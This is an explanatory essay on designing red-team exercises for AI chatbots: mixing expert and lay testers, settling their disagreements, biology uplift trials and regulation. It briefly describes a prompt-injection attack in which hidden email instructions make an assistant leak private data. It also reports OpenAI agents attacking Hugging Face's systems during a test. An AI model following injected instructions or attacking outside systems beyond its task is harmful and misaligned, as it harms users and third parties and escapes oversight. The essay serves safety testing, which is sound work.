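If two people each reject 5 per cent of the answers at random, they agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. For comparison, the judges in *STAR* scored about 0.5 on a related measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

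The review also recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the disagreements themselves. If a pharmacist and a patient agree on 12 answers out of 20, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. With so few cases, the hospital would learn more by reading the eight disagreements than by calculating a score.

### Six rules for settling a disagreement

| Rule | Most useful for | Main danger |
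|---|---|---|
| Expert override | Facts within the expert's field | Dismisses harms the expert hasn't experienced |
| Majority vote | Clear rules, among people with the same training | The larger group always wins |
| Averaging | Following one question over time | A serious warning becomes a middling score |
| Worst rating | Possible deaths or serious injuries | Too many false alarms |
| Discussion | Misread rules and missing context | The most senior person wins |
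| Keeping both judgements | Experience | Nobody makes a decision |

The results of voting and averaging depend heavily on how many people the organisers invited from each group. If five pharmacists think an answer is dangerous and 200 patients think it's fine, the pharmacists lose the vote. If the pharmacists all rate its severity as 5 and the patients all rate it as 1, the average of the 205 ratings is 1.1. Averaging the two groups separately, as NIST did, gives 3, which still hides the pharmacists' warning.

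The worst-rating rule would catch this answer, but it produces false alarms. If five people read each answer and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, about 41 per cent of good answers will be rejected by at least one reader (1 − 0.9^5). The rule seems sensible only for answers that might cause serious harm, and only until a pharmacist has checked them.

Discussion can quickly clear up a misunderstanding. Once the patient explains that she takes methadone for pain, the pharmacist may well agree that the reply was bad. But a patient may also defer to the pharmacist because he or she is a professional. So both people should write down their judgement and reasons before they meet, and the organisers should keep these records even if someone changes their mind.

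Keeping both judgements preserves the most information, but developers still have to act. Weidinger and colleagues defend arbitration because red teaming has to end in clear recommendations about safety. The hospital can keep both judgements and still arbitrate, as it did when it recorded the views of the dental patient and the doctor and left the decision to the chief pharmacist.

These rules also work better together. A pharmacist could decide whether the methadone reply was medically correct, trained annotators could decide whether it broke a rule, and the patient's account of her experience could go into the record unchanged. The developers might then find that they don't need to choose between the two testers, because the chatbot could give an equally safe answer that doesn't insult the patient. It could say that methadone and sleeping tablets can both slow breathing and tell her to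 check with her clinic, without mentioning drug abuse.

### Should experts have the last word?

Sometimes no new wording satisfies everyone, and somebody's view has to prevail. People have long had the same argument about government. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary citizens couldn't learn enough to judge every public question, and favoured leaving more of those questions to experts. The philosopher John Dewey thought that experts who never heard from the public about its needs would end up serving a few people's interests.

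Lippmann's side has a strong case when a mistake could kill someone. The earlier studies of medical chatbots suggest that patients can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so their satisfaction isn't evidence that a dose is safe. A pharmacist can give reasons that other pharmacists can check. If the hospital let many satisfied patients outvote her, it would be ignoring the only person in the exercise who could see the danger.

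But this justifies giving experts authority only over facts in their own field, and in practice their authority tends to extend further. A pharmacist who is right about breathing may be asked to judge whether a reply was insulting, which her training doesn't equip her to do. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, the experts' verdicts partly reflected a policy, and someone could accept all their facts and still reject the policy.

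One way to limit this is to make it harder for experts to lower a user's rating than to raise it. A pharmacist could raise the physical-harm rating of any answer immediately. To lower a physical-harm rating given by a patient, she would have to give a written reason and get a second clinician to agree. She couldn't lower patients' ratings of their own distress at all.

One argument for siding with users is that they live with the consequences. A patient who feels accused of drug abuse may stop using the chatbot or stop telling it what medicines she takes, which would put her health at risk. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that affected communities should arguably have priority in judging offence against them, partly because their judgement is more legitimate. On this view, a hospital should ask patients what they find humiliating even if its pharmacists could guess perfectly.

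It is hard to decide which users to listen to. Another patient on methadone might find the original reply perfectly reasonable, and neither patient speaks for the rest. The hospital could ask more people who take the medicine, but they may not agree either. If a minority finds the wording humiliating and changing it has no downside for anyone, the hospital could reasonably change it even though most patients don't mind.

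That approach stops working when patients need the part of an answer that upsets them. Valproate, an epilepsy medicine, can seriously harm an unborn baby, but stopping it suddenly can cause dangerous seizures. A pregnant woman who asks the chatbot about it may find the answer frightening, and she is the best judge of how frightening it is. The hospital has to keep the warning, but it should use her account to improve the wording and put the number of someone she can call that day at the top of the answer.

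## When does a high-stakes deployment need both groups?

The choice of testers depends on who uses the system and who can see its mistakes. The size of the possible harm affects how much testing is worth paying for, but doesn't by itself determine whom to invite. For example, a mistake in a tool that helps surgeons plan heart operations could kill someone, yet patients could do little to test the tool, since they will never use it and can't judge its plans.

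Four conditions favour a mixed exercise, and imagining each one missing shows why it matters:

- The public uses the system directly. If only pharmacists use it, they are its ordinary users as well as its experts, and one group is enough.
- Recognising an error takes specialist knowledge. If anyone can see that an answer is bad, ordinary users can test the system and judge the results alone.
- The harm depends on how people ask or what they do with the answer. If every user presses the same button and reads the same number, a pharmacist can press it herself.
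- Specialists have time to review what ordinary users produce. If nobody reads the patients' conversations, errors that patients provoke but don't notice will stay hidden.

If a hospital's only shortage is of pharmacists to serve as reviewers, it still has a reason to involve patients, but it should invite fewer of them or postpone the exercise until it finds more pharmacists.

These conditions come from reasoning about who provokes failures and who recognises them, and nobody seems to have tested them as a checklist. Schwartz and colleagues say that red teaming is especially valuable in fields such as education, healthcare and employment, where harms may be severe, emerge gradually or fall mainly on marginalised groups. That helps an organisation decide whether to red team, but not whom to include. They also describe a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, a UK research institute, in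 which an organisation identifies the groups its system is most likely to harm, then involves them more closely the greater the risk. For a medicines chatbot, that would mean recruiting people who take blood thinners before people who occasionally take paracetamol.

### Applying the conditions

| Deployment | Public uses it directly | Errors need a specialist to spot | Harm depends on the user | Who should test |
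|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines chatbot for patients | Yes | Often | Yes | Both groups |
| Mental-health support | Yes | Often | Yes | Both, with protection for testers |
| Legal or benefits advice | Yes | Often | Yes | Both groups |
| Interaction checker for pharmacists | No | Yes | Less | Pharmacists of varied experience |

The medicines chatbot is the clearest case for using both groups, because clinicians have caught errors that patients would probably have believed, and the Oxford study showed patients leaving out important symptoms. But the clinical workshops tested models that the public could already use, so they can't show whether a mixed exercise would have changed anything before a launch.

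A mental-health chatbot also needs both groups, but some of the people who would use it shouldn't be asked to test it. Suppose a charity builds a chatbot for people with depression. Someone who types "everyone would be better off without me" may be describing a mood or a plan, and a clinician is better placed to judge which replies are safe. The charity shouldn't ask a person in crisis to send such messages as a test. It could instead recruit people who have had depression and are now well, and keep a clinician on hand. Schwartz and colleagues say that organisers should have psychological protection in place before they enrol anyone.

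People who have recovered may not write as they did on their worst night, so this exercise would still miss some failures. Testing with clinicians alone would probably miss more, because they would know which details to mention.

CSET describes a general chatbot used for legal advice by people who may have no legal background and may not know about the risks of AI. If they act on false information, a court may fine them. A tenant might write, "landlord wants me out friday can he do that". She doesn't say whether she has a written agreement or what notice she received, because she doesn't know that either matters. A housing lawyer would mention both. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, seeing the mistake requires knowledge of housing law, and the tenant may give up a home she had a right to stay in.

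One defence CSET lists is for the chatbot to refuse legal questions and point people to reputable sources. The organisers then need fewer lawyers for testing, because anyone can see whether the chatbot refused, but they still need ordinary people to ask questions in many different ways. A housing charity can't use this defence if its chatbot's whole purpose is to give advice.

A tool used only by specialists rarely needs testing by the public. For example, hospital pharmacists can ask a drug interaction checker realistic questions and recognise wrong answers. The testers should still vary in experience, because a newly qualified pharmacist may ask something that a professor of pharmacology never would. If the tool also prints a leaflet for patients, patients should test the leaflet.

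Some workplace tools need a different kind of expert to test them. In CSET's other example, a company assistant can read and send email, and an attacker hides instructions in a message to make the assistant give away private data. Testing for this attack takes security engineers, and the company's customers would add little.

### When novices are the subjects of the test

Developers worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a virus. To test this, researchers have made novices the subjects of experiments that experts design and score. Dangerous biology seems to meet most of the conditions for a mixed exercise, because the person asking is a novice and it takes a specialist to tell whether the answer would work. But asking novices to report bad answers wouldn't measure the feared failure, which is a correct answer they can use.

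Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The language models were the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that filter dangerous requests.

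Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the participants with language models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

A difference of one person is very weak evidence either way. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

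There were some signs that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, although chance could explain that difference too. People with models also tended to get further through each task. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with models found them less helpful in week eight than in week two.

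The trial is also a rare test of how well experts predict what beginners can do. Subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting expected 27 per cent of the group with models and 12 per cent of the internet-only group to complete the core sequence. The researchers, who had consulted experts and run pilot tests, expected even higher rates. They also thought growing cells would be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. If experts misjudge beginners this badly in the laboratory, a hospital should be cautious about relying on its pharmacists to predict what patients will find difficult.

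On computer-based tasks, the results were very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices several kinds of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the tests had scores from experts working without language models, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

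One of these tests covers practical problems in virology. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22 per cent on it, novices using models averaged 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices evidently did not get all they could from the models, much like the patients in the Oxford study.

Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with the laboratory trial, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. They also show that a developer could get a reassuring or an alarming result depending on which of the two it measured.

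### How a trial differs from red teaming

Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved, not what the models got wrong. Their main result is a difference between two groups, which can inform a decision about safeguards but doesn't show a developer which answer to correct. To measure it, they needed a control group, random assignment, and staff who scored the samples without knowing which group had produced them, none of which a red team needs to do useful work.

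Experts can still find flaws by reading a trial's records afterwards. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants who had models and requested materials asked for the right pieces of DNA, but many had in fact requested several pieces, including wrong ones.

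In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if all 56 had started with the right materials. People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well.

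Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, although the low completion rate had looked like evidence that beginners lack manual skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Like the customer who believed the chatbot about the cold and flu sachet, the beginners needed specialists to find the errors.

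It also limits how long the trial's result will hold. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. A new trial could therefore find that models help beginners more.

Developers can't easily repeat such a trial before every launch. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each model.

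### When to keep the public out

Some exercises should exclude the public, or at least keep ordinary users away from part of the system.

The case against using ordinary users is strongest for hazardous information. If a member of the public gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the exercise has taught them how. They also couldn't judge whether the explanation was right, so the organisers would take a serious risk for little information. Hong and colleagues let novices use models without safety classifiers, but only in a supervised laboratory, with ethics approval and tasks chosen in advance. A board that included biosecurity and national security experts also considered the risks of publishing the results.

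Even experts can't test directly for some kinds of material. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, points out that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, so a company that tried to make its system produce such material could face prosecution.

Confidential data is usually easier to deal with. A benefits office that wants claimants to test its assistant can fill a copy with invented records, so that a tester who breaks in sees no real person's finances. If the office can't make a realistic copy, it should test with staff who are already allowed to see the files. It should also check where its testing software sends the conversations, since CSET warns that some tools may pass sensitive data to an outside company.

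Vulnerable people shouldn't have to relive painful experiences to improve a product. But excluding them altogether may lead to a system that fails the people who need it most. NIST suggests other ways to hear from the public, such as small user studies and anonymous surveys. For example, a charity could ask people who have recovered from an eating disorder which replies would have made their illness worse, without asking them to talk to the chatbot.

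Testing AI agents can also harm people outside the exercise. OpenAI reported that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An organisation that isn't sure it can contain an agent shouldn't ask two hundred ordinary users to try to make it misbehave. Those users could instead test a version that only describes what it would do, while security engineers test the real agent in isolation.

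In several of these cases, ordinary users can still write the questions. A benefits office could collect claimants' questions on paper, in their own words, and have authorised staff enter them. The staff would learn how the system responds to real phrasing, but they would miss the follow-up questions claimants would have asked.

### Expert testing followed by a limited release

An organisation could skip the lay testers, have experts test the system, then release it to a small number of people and watch what happens. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends staged release as an addition to red teaming, along with other ways of reducing risk such as independent audits.

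The main advantage of a limited release is that users ask real questions, so it can show how often each failure occurs in ordinary use, as a field test does. Ofcom describes two simple ways to watch for failures: letting users report harmful answers and checking a random sample of live responses.

The main disadvantage is that real people get the bad answers. Suppose a hospital opens its chatbot to 500 patients for one conversation each, and one conversation in 100 contains dangerous advice. On average, five patients will receive it. Red team testers would know not to act on it.

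The hospital may also fail to notice. If patients recognise the bad advice one time in ten, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 500 will report it. The table shows how that changes if a pharmacist, who recognises it nine times in ten, reads some of the conversations instead:

| How the hospital checks | Chance of missing the problem |
|---|---|
| Waits for patients' reports | 61% |
| Pharmacist reads a random 100 | 40% |
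| Pharmacist reads all 500 | 1% |

A limited release therefore needs about as much expert review as a mixed exercise, and the pharmacist must read the answers quickly enough to phone a patient before he takes the tablets. It would be safer for a pharmacist to approve each answer before the patient sees it. This is slow, but for the first few hundred patients it would combine real questions with expert judgement and keep dangerous advice from reaching most of them.

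Limited release works best when the organisation can undo its mistakes. METR's proposal to run trials between releases rests on a similar assumption. A developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. The hospital can switch off its chatbot in a minute, but that won't reverse a bleed that has already happened. A mistake in legal advice may come to light only after a tenant has moved out or missed an appeal deadline, and the trial release may be over by then.

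For the pharmacists' interaction checker, expert testing followed by a limited release is probably enough, because each user can check the answer before acting on it. For the patients' chatbot, it would be better to hold the mixed exercise first and use the limited release to find what the exercise missed.

### Do any rules require both groups?

The European Union's AI Act doesn't appear to require that both experts and ordinary users test general-purpose AI models. According to Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause.

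In July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. CSET describes the code as voluntary but thinks it could influence expectations of developers worldwide. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies that provide models with systemic risk, and excludes AI systems built on those models. A hospital that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would therefore normally fall outside the chapter, although the model's developer might not. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which the hospital would need to check.

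Developers that sign the code accept several duties that resemble parts of a mixed exercise. They must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't find a suitably qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A team made up entirely of specialists could meet the code's main criteria for evaluators, which are independence and qualifications. Developers must also submit a report on the model's risks and outside evaluations before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

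In the UK, Ofcom says it may in future recommend red teaming to the online services it regulates, but its 2024 paper isn't formal guidance. NIST's guide is voluntary and leaves the type of red teaming to each organisation.

This doesn't settle what the law requires elsewhere. A hospital in the United States would have to separately check its state's audit laws and medical device guidance, including whether its chatbot counts as a device.

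Lawmakers would need to define red teaming before requiring it. Feffer and colleagues ask whether the practice is concrete enough to base regulation on, given how much it varies. If a law said only that a hospital must "red team" its chatbot, the hospital could comply by having three engineers spend an afternoon on it. A more useful rule would make the hospital publish who took part, what they tested and which flaws it left unfixed. It could also require the hospital to justify leaving out patients or pharmacists, which would be more flexible than always requiring both.

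### Why a completed exercise doesn't show that a system is safe

Even a well-run mixed exercise tests only what its organisers thought to include. CSET compares AI red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank. If the bank gives them lockpicks, they will test the doors, and its managers may feel secure even though a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the vault. Similarly, a hospital whose testers all look for dangerous doses may wrongly assume that its system protects privacy.

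Software can add to the problem. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests on a model. More than half of those 18 used AI to score the answers, and none had a built-in way for people to score them. A hospital could buy one of these tools, get a long report and believe it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, even though no pharmacist or patient had read any of the answers.

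Some harms also take longer to develop than an exercise lasts. Suppose patients come to trust the chatbot so much that they stop phoning the clinic about side effects. Every answer might be correct, and two hundred testers with an hour each would find nothing wrong. Schwartz and colleagues recommend observing people over several sessions, days or weeks apart, to see how they adapt to a system.

The system may change as well, so Schwartz and colleagues suggest repeating the red teaming in rounds. Rerunning the old conversations after an update isn't enough, since the developers will have fixed the answers to those questions first. The hospital should also invite some new testers.

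Most importantly, red teaming makes a system safer only if the organisation acts on the findings. Ofcom advises companies to keep open the option of cancelling a launch if a system proves too vulnerable, and Barrett and colleagues want risk assessments to inform each decision on whether to proceed. The hospital should decide before testing begins which results would stop the launch. It might refuse to launch if any flaw that could kill someone remains unfixed, or if pharmacists have read fewer than half of the patients' conversations. If it sets these limits after testing, with the launch date already announced, it will be tempted to choose limits the chatbot already meets.

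The hospital should be equally specific when it tells patients about the results. "Tested by doctors and patients" sounds like a guarantee. It would be more honest to say that 12 pharmacists and 200 patients tested the March version, that nobody tested questions about children's medicines, and that parents should phone the clinic about those.
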